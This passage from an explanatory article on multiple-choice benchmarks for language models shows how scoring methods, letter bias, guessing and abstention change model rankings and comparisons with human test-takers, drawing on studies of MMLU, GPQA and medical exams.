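which, if there are no ties, is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order. Small changes to the prompt's wording left this above 0.9. Changing the scoring method pushed it to 0.75 or below, and so did replacing A, B, C and D with unusual symbols. When every correct answer was at A, it fell to 0.455, so only 25 of the 55 pairs kept their order.

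Yi 6B fell from third place to seventh or eighth when the test used rare symbols or the cloze format, while Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B never moved more than two places. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that Yi had adapted to the benchmark's usual style, but couldn't check because its training data is not public. They recommend listing the options and scoring the full answers, the hybrid that Biderman and colleagues tested, because it reduces the preference for particular letters. They concede that it isn't fully robust either, and it can lower the scores of models that handle letters well, such as Mistral 7B.

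The effect also depends on the benchmark. In *Beyond Metrics*, Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 without worked examples, using letter scoring and three forms of full-answer scoring. On MMLU and HellaSwag, the four models ranked in the same order under all four methods. On OpenBookQA, Mistral 7B led Llama 2 70B by 64.6% to 61.2% with letter scoring but trailed it by 54.0% to 65.4% with raw full-answer scores. Of these two leads, only Mistral 7B's 3.4 points is small for a test of 500 questions.

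On MedQA, a set of questions from medical board exams, all four models scored between 22.9% and 25.1% by letter, roughly what guessing would produce. Their raw full-answer scores ranged from 28.4% to 50.8%. Llama 2 70B scored 66.5% by letter on MMLU in the same study, so its 25.1% on MedQA probably reflects a problem with the prompt or the letters more than a lack of knowledge.

In a newer example, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, in four ways on the same MMLU questions. Three of them gave between 75.2% and 77.2%, including ordinary letter scoring with five worked examples (75.8%). The fourth gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. It placed the question inside a chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply, and read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply. This difference would be enough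 to move a model from the middle of a ranking to the bottom.

In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, Gemma 4 ranked first of eight models on RedSage-Bench when scored by letter and seventh when scored by written answer, while Qwen3.6 rose from seventh by letter to a tie for first by written answer. The other six stayed in nearly the same order relative to one another, and the only pairs among them that swapped places were less than one point apart under both methods. So a ranking may look stable overall and still be badly wrong about a particular model.

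Two models with nearly equal total scores may get them by favoring different letters. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two variants of Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 out of 250 questions right on a task about humorous edits to names. One was about 30 points more accurate when the right answer was A, and the other about 35 points more accurate when it was C.

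To measure this over the whole benchmark, they modelled the probability $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert + \delta_{m,c_i}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's overall performance and $\beta_i$ is how easy the question is. The third term, the distance between the model and the question on a fitted map, captures which questions suit which models. The last term, $\delta_{m,c_i}$, is the model's tendency to do better or worse when the correct answer is $c_i$, such as "Yes" or "B". Two models differed by only 14 correct answers, but leaving out this last term moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions.

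In a separate test of 18 models on four benchmarks, questions with the same correct answer clustered more strongly on the map under letter scoring than when the program compared answer texts. This fits the evidence that many models favour certain letters. But the adjusted ranking may not be the true one, because questions whose correct answer is "Yes" may also differ in content from those whose correct answer is "No".

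### A model that guesses and a model that abstains

Rankings can also change because some models guess more often than others when they can't answer a question. Suppose two models take a four-option test of 100 questions. Model P can answer 60 without guessing and guesses on the other 40. Model Q can answer 70 and writes "I don't know" for the other 30. The evaluator marks "I don't know" as wrong. On the questions each model can't answer, P's guesses and Q's letter probabilities are no better than chance.

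| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Answers known | 60 | 70 |
| Written answers: right | 70 | 70 |
| Written answers: wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Written answers: blank | 0 | 30 |
| Written accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy under letter scoring | 70% | 77.5% |

P gains 10 points from its 40 guesses, which equals Q's lead in knowledge, so the two models tie in written accuracy. Letter scoring assigns Q an answer to each of the 30 questions it left blank, and a quarter of these are right on average, which adds 7.5 points to Q's score.

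If Q could answer only 68 questions without guessing, it would score lower than P on written answers (68% to 70%) but higher by most probable letter (76% to 70%). In general, an abstaining model ranks lower on written answers and higher by letter whenever it can answer more questions without guessing than the guesser can, but fewer than the guesser gets right in total (here, between 60 and 70). With ten options this range is narrower, because guessing would add only 4 points to P's score.

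Letter scoring ranks P and Q correctly by what they know, which is a point in its favour. But it gives no credit for Q's restraint. In writing, P makes 30 mistakes and Q makes none, whereas the letter scores suggest 30 and 22.5. A user who acts on the answers might care more about that difference than about the ten extra answers Q knows. (A rule that deducts points for wrong answers would separate the two models in writing as well.)

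The same arithmetic affects comparisons over time. If P's developer trained it to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, without changing its knowledge, its written accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%. The model would appear to have become worse, even though its letter score had not changed.

### Why accuracy follows training less closely than probability

Developers would like to predict how a large model will perform before paying to train it. They can predict its average loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, fairly reliably from the amount of training computation. Benchmark accuracy has been harder to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) trace part of the difficulty to how accuracy is calculated.

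They tested five families of base models with up to 13 billion parameters, many of them at several points during training, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They estimated training compute as $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each question, they then calculated how closely the models' scores in a family rose with compute, using four successive scores:

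1. The log-probability of the correct answer. On ARC's Challenge set, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions.
2. The probability itself. Turning a logarithm back into a probability keeps the models in the same order, so rank correlations stay the same.
3. The restricted probability, which compares the correct answer only with the other listed options. Now only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75.
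4. Accuracy, which is 1 if the correct answer has the largest value and 0 otherwise. The correlations fell further.

The harness normally scores ARC by full answers, so these percentages don't come from letters. The other benchmarks, including MMLU, showed similar patterns, and the calculation is the same for letters and full answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the restricted probabilities instead of counting only right and wrong, but it did not restore the lost correlation.

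The cause is the probability of the wrong options. If the correct option has a restricted probability of 0.4 on a four-option question, the answer counts as right when each wrong option has 0.2, and as wrong when one of them has 0.6. More training usually raises the probability of the correct answer, but it often raises the wrong ones too, since a better model also learns what a plausible answer looks like. An invented example shows what can happen:

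| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.0005 | 0.020 |
| Probability of each other wrong option | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Log-probability of the correct option | −6.9 | −4.6 |
| Restricted probability of the correct option | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Result | right | wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option ten times the probability that the smaller one did, yet it now gets the question wrong. In the actual data, the probabilities on the wrong options could differ by several orders of magnitude between questions with the same probability on the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such shifts don't cancel out over a benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer.

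Some of the last drop may occur because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1, which limits how strongly it can correlate with compute. For example, a question that every model answers correctly shows no trend. This does not explain the drop from 90% to 40%, which happens while the score is still a continuous number.

Researchers still disagree about how well total accuracy can be predicted. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that benchmark accuracy scales predictably with training compute, and fits a simple formula directly to accuracy. This finding is compatible with the results for individual questions, but it is evidence against the idea that their irregularities make the total unpredictable. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), however, reports that a formula fitted to ordinary accuracy predicted scores that were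 too high. It proposes giving models varying amounts of help with the questions. Accuracy then rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for small models that score near zero without it.

### More probability on the options, but not always more right answers

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) tested six models on three benchmarks and found that a model's option mass, its total probability on the listed options, is not always a good guide to its accuracy. Low option mass could hurt accuracy if the right answer loses probability to other ways of saying the same thing. For example, "bathtub" may take probability from "whirlpool bath", allowing the wrong option "puddle" to win.

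They first worked out when the missing probability could matter. Let $M$ be the option mass, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the probabilities of the two most probable options. Synonyms cannot change the result if

$$1 - M < P_1 - P_2$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 to "puddle", the option mass is 0.90. Even if the remaining 0.10 were all on synonyms of "puddle", counting it would raise "puddle" only to 0.45, still below "whirlpool bath".

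A lettered list of options and a single worked example raised the option mass to nearly 100% for all six models. This probably explains why forced and generated letters gave similar scores in Hugging Face's comparison, where the prompts had five worked examples. When almost all the probability is on the letters, the most probable letter is nearly always the most probable token. Without worked examples, the two scores can differ widely, as they did for Llama 3.1 8B in Cappelletti and colleagues' tests.

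Accuracy rose with option mass for some models and fell for others. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the two across prompts was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, both trained to follow instructions. For curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, it was −0.84, so prompts that put more probability on the options tended to produce fewer right answers. Meta's OPT 30B showed a similar negative relationship.

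Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured the effects of the options and the question separately. On MMLU without worked examples, showing the options raised the average option mass from 0% to about 67%, while accuracy stayed close to chance. Adding the question raised the option mass by only about three more percentage points but raised accuracy by about twelve. A model uses the list of options mostly to identify which answers are allowed, and the question helps it choose among them.

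They advise leaving the options out of the prompt for base models and listing them with letters for instruction-tuned ones. The advice for base models is now outdated. They tested three base models from 2020 to 2022, but Llama3-70B, a base model from 2024, scored almost 25 points higher on ARC's Challenge set with letters than with answer texts. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), on choosing reliable tests for base models, still considers letters, full answers and a hybrid of the two.

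### Using the probabilities to audit a benchmark

The probabilities that accuracy discards may also reveal something about the questions. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, recorded two numbers for each question. One is the restricted probability of the chosen letter. The other describes how the remaining probability is divided among the letters the model did not choose:

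$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_i p'_i \log_2 p'_i}{\log_2(n-1)}$$

Here $p'_i$ is the share of the remaining probability on letter $i$, and $n$ is the number of options. The result is 1 if the other options share that probability equally and 0 if one option has all of it. Song and Park treated the two numbers as coordinates and calculated the average distance between questions. Across 1,000 questions from each benchmark and three models with seven to nine billion parameters, this distance was lowest for ARC (0.404) and highest for MMLU (0.479), so the models' confidence and the competition between options varied most on MMLU.

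These figures depend on the models tested as well as the benchmark. For two of the three larger models tested, HellaSwag ranked first instead of MMLU. The small models' values of $H_{\text{norm}}$ for individual questions hardly agreed, with average rank correlations from 0.03 on MMLU to 0.18 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. This fits the account by Schaeffer and colleagues, since it suggests that how one model treats the wrong options poorly predicts how another will.

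Song and Park therefore used a different test to find faulty questions. They replaced the wrong options with the names of cities, which should make the right answer obvious, and accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7%. Of 30 remaining failures checked by hand, 21 were side effects of the method, such as a question about where to go to eat blowfish, for which Tokyo is a reasonable answer. The other nine pointed to possible faults in the questions, including an MMLU item where a spreadsheet had turned the fraction 1/6 into "6-Jan". Among 373 MMLU questions that experts had also reviewed, the method raised no false alarms but found only two of the nine flawed questions.

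In another experiment, they replaced the correct option with the words "No Answer" and counted that as the right choice. Average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 17.1% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and from 91.4% to 40.8% on ARC. The models usually chose a wrong answer over "No Answer". A model might read "No Answer" as a blank entry rather than as "none of the above", so clearer wording might have produced a smaller drop.

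## Are comparisons with human test-takers fair?

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" reports two human scores on MMLU, 34.5% and 89.8%, without saying whether the people behind them could leave questions blank. This matters because a person earns nothing for a blank, while a model earns a quarter of a point on average for a blind guess on a four-option question. Blanks can determine whether people or models score higher when their scores are close, but the effect is too small to explain the large leads that recent models have on medical exams.

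### The two human scores on MMLU

Hendrycks and colleagues got the 34.5% from non-specialist workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Where they report the score, they do not say how many workers took part, how long the workers had or whether they could skip a question.

The 89.8% is an estimate that Hendrycks and colleagues made without having anyone take MMLU. They looked up how well test-takers at the 95th percentile had done on the real exams behind the questions, and made "an educated guess" where they had no figure. On the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the source of the professional medicine questions, the 95th percentile is about 87%. The estimate therefore combines results from a different group of strong candidates for each exam, and no single person could be expected to reach it across all 57 subjects.

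Other researchers labeled these numbers less carefully when they reused them. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, lists the 34.5% as the "average human rater" and the 89.8% as "average human expert performance". The second label is misleading, because a candidate at the 95th percentile is far above the average. Gopher scored 60.0% under probability scoring, which did not let it leave a question blank.

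Whether a model beats humans can also depend on which human score is used. On RACE-h, a high-school reading test, Gopher scored 71.6%, higher than the 69.4% of Mechanical Turk workers but far below a "human ceiling" of 94.2%, which is under 100% only because some questions are ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

### GPQA and BIG-bench

GPQA is a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are meant to be hard even for people with a search engine. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes its Diamond subset of 198 questions and lists an accuracy of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs and reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, that the model surpassed them. The experts scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' news report *In awe scientists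 impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The model scored 77.3% with one attempt per question and 78.0% by majority vote over 64 attempts. OpenAI does not say how many experts took part, how long they had or whether they could skip questions, and Artificial Analysis doesn't mention skipping either.

Some scoring rules put the model at a disadvantage. The research group Epoch AI, for example, gives no points on GPQA Diamond for a reply that doesn't include "Answer:" followed by a letter. A model can therefore score below chance through bad formatting alone, which is unlikely to happen to a human expert.

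BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks, for which human raters also supplied scores. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reuses some of the questions, but its description of their source doesn't mention whether the original raters could skip any. Its own participants rated each possible answer instead of choosing one, using a slider from 1 (definitely disagree) to 100 (definitely agree). For example, one question describes Robin, who missed a flight and got a lift from Cameron, and asks what will happen to Robin next. Participants who were unsure could leave the sliders near the middle, so the researchers could record doubt without a blank or a guess.

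Benchmark reports often omit details of how people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle images. Of these, 49 have a human baseline, but only one states a time limit for the people and only one states their screen resolution. The audit covers 14 details per benchmark, including how researchers recruited participants, but not whether participants could leave a question blank.

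*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state at least how much time human test-takers had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also explain how they motivated people to do well. The standard recommends using the same metrics for people and models wherever possible, and warns that a poorly run human test can set the baseline too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is. Failing to count the questions people left blank could have the same effect.

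### Fifty blanks against fifty guesses

Suppose a person and a model take a test of 100 four-option questions, and each knows the answers to 50. The person leaves the other 50 blank, and the model guesses at random. On average, the results are:

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Right because known | 50 | 50 |
| Right by luck | 0 | 12.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 37.5 |
| Blank | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 62.5% |
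| Points after deducting 1/3 per error | 50 | 50 |

The model's lead of 12.5 points comes entirely from guessing. The usual correction for guessing on four-option questions deducts a third of a point for each error, which removes 37.5/3 = 12.5 points and makes the two scores equal. On a single test, the model's accuracy would usually fall between 56% and 69%, depending on luck. Letter scoring gives the same expected result even if the model would have written "I don't know" 50 times.

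The example also gives a way to check published comparisons. If people get a share $a$ of the questions right and leave a share $b$ blank, filling the blanks at random would raise their expected accuracy to

$$a + \frac{b}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of options. The blanks can't exceed the questions that people failed to get right, so $b$ is at most $1-a$. This puts a limit on how much unreported blanks could have lowered a human score, as long as the guesses would have been blind:

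| Human score | Reported | If every miss was a blank, filled at random | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% | 50.9% | GPT-3, 43.9% |
| MMLU, expert estimate | 89.8% | 92.4% | Gopher, 60.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's experts | just under 70% | about 77% | o1, 77.3% |

GPT-3's 9.4-point lead over the workers would disappear if the workers had left about 38% of the questions blank. But paid online tasks often require an answer to every question, so they may not have been able to skip any. OpenAI's experts would have matched o1 only if they had left blank nearly all the questions they missed, which seems unlikely. Blanks hardly affect the estimate of expert accuracy on MMLU, because it assumes that experts leave blank or get wrong so few questions.

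For current models, the fairness of the comparison with humans no longer affects the outcome on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a ranking last updated in September 2026, puts Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

### Two Spanish exams with negative marking

Exams with negative marking already contain a correction for guessing. Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues (2025), in *When AI models take the exam*, used four final exams from the medical school of Miguel Hernández University in Spain. They compared 442 exam scores from third- and fourth-year students with the results of five models, among them OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Every question had four options. The score out of 10 was

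$$\frac{10\,(C - R\,W)}{N}$$

where $C$ is the number of correct answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones, $N$ the number of questions and $R$ the deduction per error.

| Course | Deduction $R$ | Students' mean | Models' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 0.25 | 4.28 | 9.43 |
| Respiratory medicine | 0.25 | 5.78 | 7.90 |
| Cardiovascular medicine | 0.33 | 5.28 | 8.55 |
| Neurology | 0.33 | 7.32 | 9.30 |

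Over all four courses, the models averaged 8.75 and the students 5.76. The prompt gave the size of the deduction and included the instruction "If unsure, omit answer. Try to maximize your final score." All five models answered every question.

On average, the models lost nothing by answering every question. With a deduction of 0.25, as in infectious diseases and respiratory medicine, a blind guess among four options gains 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.0625 points on average. Getting the highest expected score in those subjects therefore meant ignoring the advice to leave questions out. With a deduction of 0.33, a blind guess is worth almost zero, and any partial knowledge makes a guess worth more.

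Ros-Arlanzón and colleagues do not report how many questions the students left blank, but the scoring formula limits how much blank answers could have lowered their scores. A student with the average score of 4.28 in infectious diseases could have left at most 57% of the questions blank. Guessing at random on all of them would have added less than 0.4 points on average, and the models scored more than five points higher than the students. In neurology and cardiovascular medicine, the students would have gained almost nothing by guessing.

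The models answered these questions better than the human test-takers, but under unequal conditions. The models had no explicit time limit, and two of them skipped the cardiovascular questions with images because their interfaces could not display the images.

An earlier study shows the effect of the marking rule more clearly, because one of its models failed the exam. In *Evaluating AI Competence in Specialized Medicine*, Ros-Arlanzón and Perez-Sempere (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Valencian health service's 2022 exam for selecting neurologists. The 120 human candidates were qualified specialists competing for 38 posts. The exam had 77 valid questions, deducted a third of a point per error and required more than 4.5 points out of 10 to pass. The human median was 5.91, and 32 neurologists failed.

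GPT-4 got 63 questions right in its better attempt and scored 7.57, which put it 17th in a combined ranking of 122. GPT-3.5 got 42 right, or 54.5%. It answered the other 35 wrongly, so its score was

$$\frac{10\,(42 - 35/3)}{77} = 3.94$$

and it came 116th. A neurologist with only 36 right answers and 41 blanks would have scored 4.68 and passed. Ranked by accuracy, that neurologist would have come below GPT-3.5.

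For the same reason, the human median of 5.91 can't be read as an accuracy of 59%. A candidate who made no errors and left the rest blank would need 59% right answers for that score, while one who answered everything would need 69%. GPT-4's 81.8% is clearly above both. (The ranking uses the better of two attempts for each model, an advantage the neurologists did not have, but the attempts differed by only one right answer.)

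The prompt in this study also advised against answering when unsure, and again both models answered every question. Ros-Arlanzón and Perez-Sempere treat this as a sign of overconfidence, but it is weak evidence because here too, guessing did not lower scores on average.

### "Don't know" on the German progress test

Medical schools in Germany, Austria and Switzerland use a progress test, which students of all years take at regular intervals. Its 200 questions are at graduate level, so beginners cannot be expected to know most of the answers. Each question includes a "don't know" option to discourage blind guessing. In *ChatGPT in medical school*, Friederichs, Friederichs and März (2023) entered two of these tests into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It answered 65.5% of the evaluable questions correctly and never chose "don't know".

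They compared this with the students' share of correct answers, in which a "don't know" counts as an error. The table's last column shows how high this share could have been if every miss was a "don't know" and the students had guessed instead, assuming four real options per question.

| Group | Correct | If every miss was a "don't know", filled at random |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 18.0% | 38.5% |
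| Third year | 37.1% | 52.8% |
| Fifth year | 52.7% | 64.5% |
| Sixth year | 60.7% | 70.5% |
| ChatGPT | 65.5% | – |

The first-year result of 18.0% is below what blind guessing would earn with four or five options, which suggests that students often declined to answer. *Informed consent for surgery*, a study of progress test questions on the law of consent, reports that on two of the questions, 62% to 67% of first-semester students in Berlin chose "don't know" or gave no answer, as did 18% to 22% of tenth-semester students. Two questions on one legal topic can't represent the whole test, but they show that declining to answer remains common even among advanced students.

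ChatGPT's lead over students in the first three years is much too large for "don't know" answers to explain. Its lead over the sixth-years is less certain. Guessing would have closed this gap of 4.8 percentage points if the sixth-years had chosen "don't know" on about 19% of the questions. Friederichs and colleagues do not report how often sixth-years chose it, and their statistical test found no significant difference between ChatGPT and students from the fourth year onwards.

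The study also scored unusable replies from ChatGPT more leniently than blanks from students. If a reply was unclear or named several options including a correct one, the study excluded the question from ChatGPT's total. This happened for only five of 400 questions, so counting those replies as wrong would lower ChatGPT's accuracy only to about 64.7%.

Progress tests can also use a harsher rule. *Spontaneously retrievable knowledge of German general practitioners depending on time since graduation* reports doctors' total scores on a shortened version of the German test as correct minus false answers. By this measure, ChatGPT would get 65.5 − 34.5 = 31 points out of 100, and the sixth-year students would overtake it if they had chosen "don't know" on just 10% of the questions. But this rule would be unfair to ChatGPT, because a blind guess among four options loses half a point on average and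 nobody had told the model that wrong answers would lose points.

These details matter less with newer models. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* (Meyer, Karay and colleagues, 2025) used the October 2024 progress test, on which the three models scored between 92.5% and 96% and the students averaged 35%. Even if the students had answered "don't know" to every question they missed, guessing instead would have raised their average only to about 51%. The remaining gap of more than 40 points is a real difference in performance on these questions, but it doesn't show that the models know more than a graduate, because the average includes students who had not yet studied much of the material.

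### Re-asking GPT-4 or marking it wrong

A model can also fail to give a valid answer, and researchers then have to decide whether to let it try again. Of two studies that tested GPT-4 on Japan's national medical licensing exam, one allowed a second attempt and the other did not.

In *Accuracy of ChatGPT on Medical Questions in the National Medical Licensing Examination*, Yanagita, Yokokawa and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 292 text questions from the 2022 exam. On the first attempt, it answered 227 correctly (77.7%) and 47 wrongly. It gave no valid choice on the other 18, choosing two to four options on 15 questions that allowed only one and no option on three. The researchers asked these 18 again with an added instruction such as "choose one", and the number of correct answers rose to 237, or 81.2% (the paper prints 81.5%).

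GPT-4 answered ten of the 18 repeated questions correctly. Blind guessing among five options would have produced about four correct answers, so GPT-4 probably had some relevant knowledge that its first replies did not give in the required form. The second chance helped GPT-3.5 more, since it had at first given no valid answer to 47 questions. Its accuracy rose from 34.9% to 42.8%, partly because the researchers split up questions that contained several queries.

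In *Performance of Generative Pretrained Transformer on the National Medical Licensing Examination*, Tanaka, Nakata and colleagues (2024) marked a reply wrong if it gave no answer or the wrong number of answers. Their main test used 262 text questions from the 2023 exam. GPT-4 earned 82.7% of the points on essential questions (pass mark 80.0%) and 77.2% on the rest (pass mark 74.6%).

The strict rule lowered GPT-4's scores very little, because only two replies were invalid. If both had been right, the scores would have been 83.3% and 77.8%. Tanaka and colleagues had already reduced invalid replies by refining their prompts on the previous year's exam. On that exam, GPT-3.5 gave invalid output on 14.8% of questions with a simple English prompt and on 7.6% with the refined one. GPT-4 did so on 1.0% with the refined prompt. Refining the prompt achieved much of what Yanagita and colleagues achieved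 by asking again.

Marking invalid replies wrong is closer to a human exam, where a candidate who ticks two boxes doesn't get a second try. Asking again measures the model's knowledge better, but researchers who do it should also publish the first-attempt score, as Yanagita and colleagues did.

The Japanese exam also has a rule for human candidates that neither study applied to the models. Some wrong options describe harmful treatments, and candidates who choose too many of them (more than two in 2023) fail, whatever their total score. Tanaka and colleagues could not apply the rule because the ministry does not publish which options count. Human candidates therefore had a reason to avoid risky guesses, but the rule did not affect GPT-4's result.

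### When people have to answer too

One reply is that people also guess when they must answer every question on a test, so their accuracy includes lucky guesses just as a model's does. In the example with 100 questions, the person would then also score 62.5% on average, and the comparison would be fair without any correction.

An experiment with Dutch radiologists in training supports this reply. In *The don't know option in progress testing*, Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015) divided 200 true-or-false questions into two tests, A and B, and randomly assigned 337 trainees to two groups. One group took test A with a "don't know" option and then had to answer every question on test B. The other took B with the option and then A without it. When the option was available, trainees lost a point for each wrong answer, and they knew the rules in advance.

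The published averages make it possible to work out what a coin toss on every "don't know" would have added:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Option allowed: correct | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| Option allowed: "don't know" | 26.4% | 29.8% |
| Option allowed: wrong | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| Expected accuracy if a coin toss replaced each "don't know" | 65.8% | 67.2% |
| Actual accuracy when all had to answer | 65.4% | 67.5% |

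Having to answer raised trainees' accuracy by 13 to 15 percentage points, almost exactly as much as blind guessing would. They were assigned to groups at random, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the increase. Deducting a point per error from the scores of those who had to answer gives 30.8% for test A and 35.0% for test B, very close to the 31.5% and 34.3% scored by those who could decline. The correction therefore worked well for group averages. With four options per question, guessing instead of leaving the same number of blanks would have raised accuracy by half as much.

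People who must answer can also use partial knowledge. *The progress test of medicine*, on the Dutch test for medical students, describes a trial in which students who did not know an answer also marked the option they thought most likely. Their share of correct answers rose when these forced choices were counted, which the paper presents as a sign of partial knowledge. But blind guessing would also raise the share, so the result is evidence of partial knowledge only if the forced choices were right more often than chance.

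The reply about forced answers therefore justifies comparing plain accuracy only where people could not decline to answer. It doesn't apply to the German progress test, and it is unclear from the published descriptions of MMLU and GPQA whether people could decline. Where they could, the number of questions they left blank is enough for a rough adjustment.

Comparisons with individual people are harder to adjust, because people differ in how willing they are to guess. Ravesloot and colleagues found that trainees who often chose "don't know" scored lower under negative marking than others with similar knowledge and experience. For each additional percentage point of "don't knows", scores were about 0.39 points lower for men and 0.25 points lower for women. Part of this gap may reflect differences in knowledge, because the forced-answer test used to measure knowledge was not very reliable. But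 if caution does lower scores, a model's rank among human candidates, such as GPT-4's 17th place among the neurologists, depends partly on how willing those candidates were to guess.

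## Do models abstain when the test allows it?

Models abstain more often when a test lists it as an option than when the instructions only permit it. Even with that option, many recent models choose a wrong answer when researchers remove the correct one. Some models also abstain on questions they could have answered.

### Three ways to allow abstention

Evaluators can add an option such as "I don't know" or "none of the above", or leave the list unchanged and tell the model that it may decline. They can also delete the correct option, so that declining is the only right response. A test can combine these methods. For example, deleting "Mercury" from the earlier question about which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun leaves Venus, Mars and Earth. The evaluator could then add "none of the above" as option D, or ask the model to answer "none" if no option fits.

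A model that picks "I don't know" abstains, whereas one that picks "none of the above" claims, rightly or wrongly, that no other option is correct. Once the correct answer, "Mercury", is removed from the options, a model that knows it should confidently pick "none of the above", and one that doesn't should pick "I don't know". Most experiments count both choices as declining, so a model can fail them because it doesn't know the answer as well as because it is reluctant to decline.

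If "I don't know" is option E, letter scoring compares five probabilities and records an abstention only when E has the highest. A model's bias for or against certain letters therefore affects how often it abstains. An instruction that permits declining may shift the letter probabilities, but the program still records a letter. If the evaluator deletes the correct option and puts nothing in its place, every recorded answer is wrong.

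*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses such an option and corrects for letter bias. Its questions have several right answers, so the program picks the most probable letter, removes that option and asks again. From the second round on, the list includes "none of the above", and the program stops if that is more probable than the remaining options. "None of the above" worked better than "I don't know" as a signal to stop.

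### "None of the above" as an option

An early test of this kind used letter scoring. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, replaced option D of every MMLU question with "none of the above". The new option was correct wherever D had been, on about a quarter of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply. Even their largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, chose "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it 20 worked examples instead of five did not help.

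The change also harmed calibration. If a model is well calibrated, answers given a probability of 70%, for example, are right about 70% of the time. The largest model was well calibrated on ordinary MMLU questions, but much less so for option D when it read "none of the above". Kadavath and colleagues point out that an ordinary question only requires a model to weigh the options against one another, while "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each one is correct. But the same model was well calibrated when they showed it a single answer and asked whether it was true. It could apparently judge answers one at a time, but made poor use of that ability when "none of the above" was one of the lettered options.

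Newer models that reason in writing have a similar weakness. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on two altered versions of suitable MMLU questions. In the first version, "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, and scores hardly changed. In the second, it replaced the correct option, and scores fell by 30–50% for most models. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. A model that never picked "none of the above" would show an extreme form of this pattern, losing nothing on the first version and scoring zero on the second.

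The average loss ranged from 18% in college mathematics to 66% in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem before looking at the options, but has to compare the options in an ethics question. Another possible reason is that the second-best option in ethics becomes defensible once the best one is removed. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions by having GPT-4o label which ones were suitable, but its labels agreed with human judgement on only 72.4% of a sample of 200. Students also did worse when "none of the above" was the right answer, with their average score falling from 61.4% to 41.8% in an earlier study that Tam and colleagues cite.

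### Removed answers and an announced penalty

A model that doesn't know the answer to a question can't be expected to notice that it is missing. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, therefore looked at questions that each model had already shown it could solve:

1. They put 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro to each model three times and kept those it got right every time.
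2. They deleted the correct option and asked again, announcing 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for the reply "ABSTAIN".
3. They counted how often the model still chose one of the nine wrong options.

Before the experiment, they discarded 119 questions that had a faulty answer key or a second defensible option. One of these asked for a ratio and offered both "1:04" and "15:60", which are equivalent, so deleting one would still have left a correct answer.

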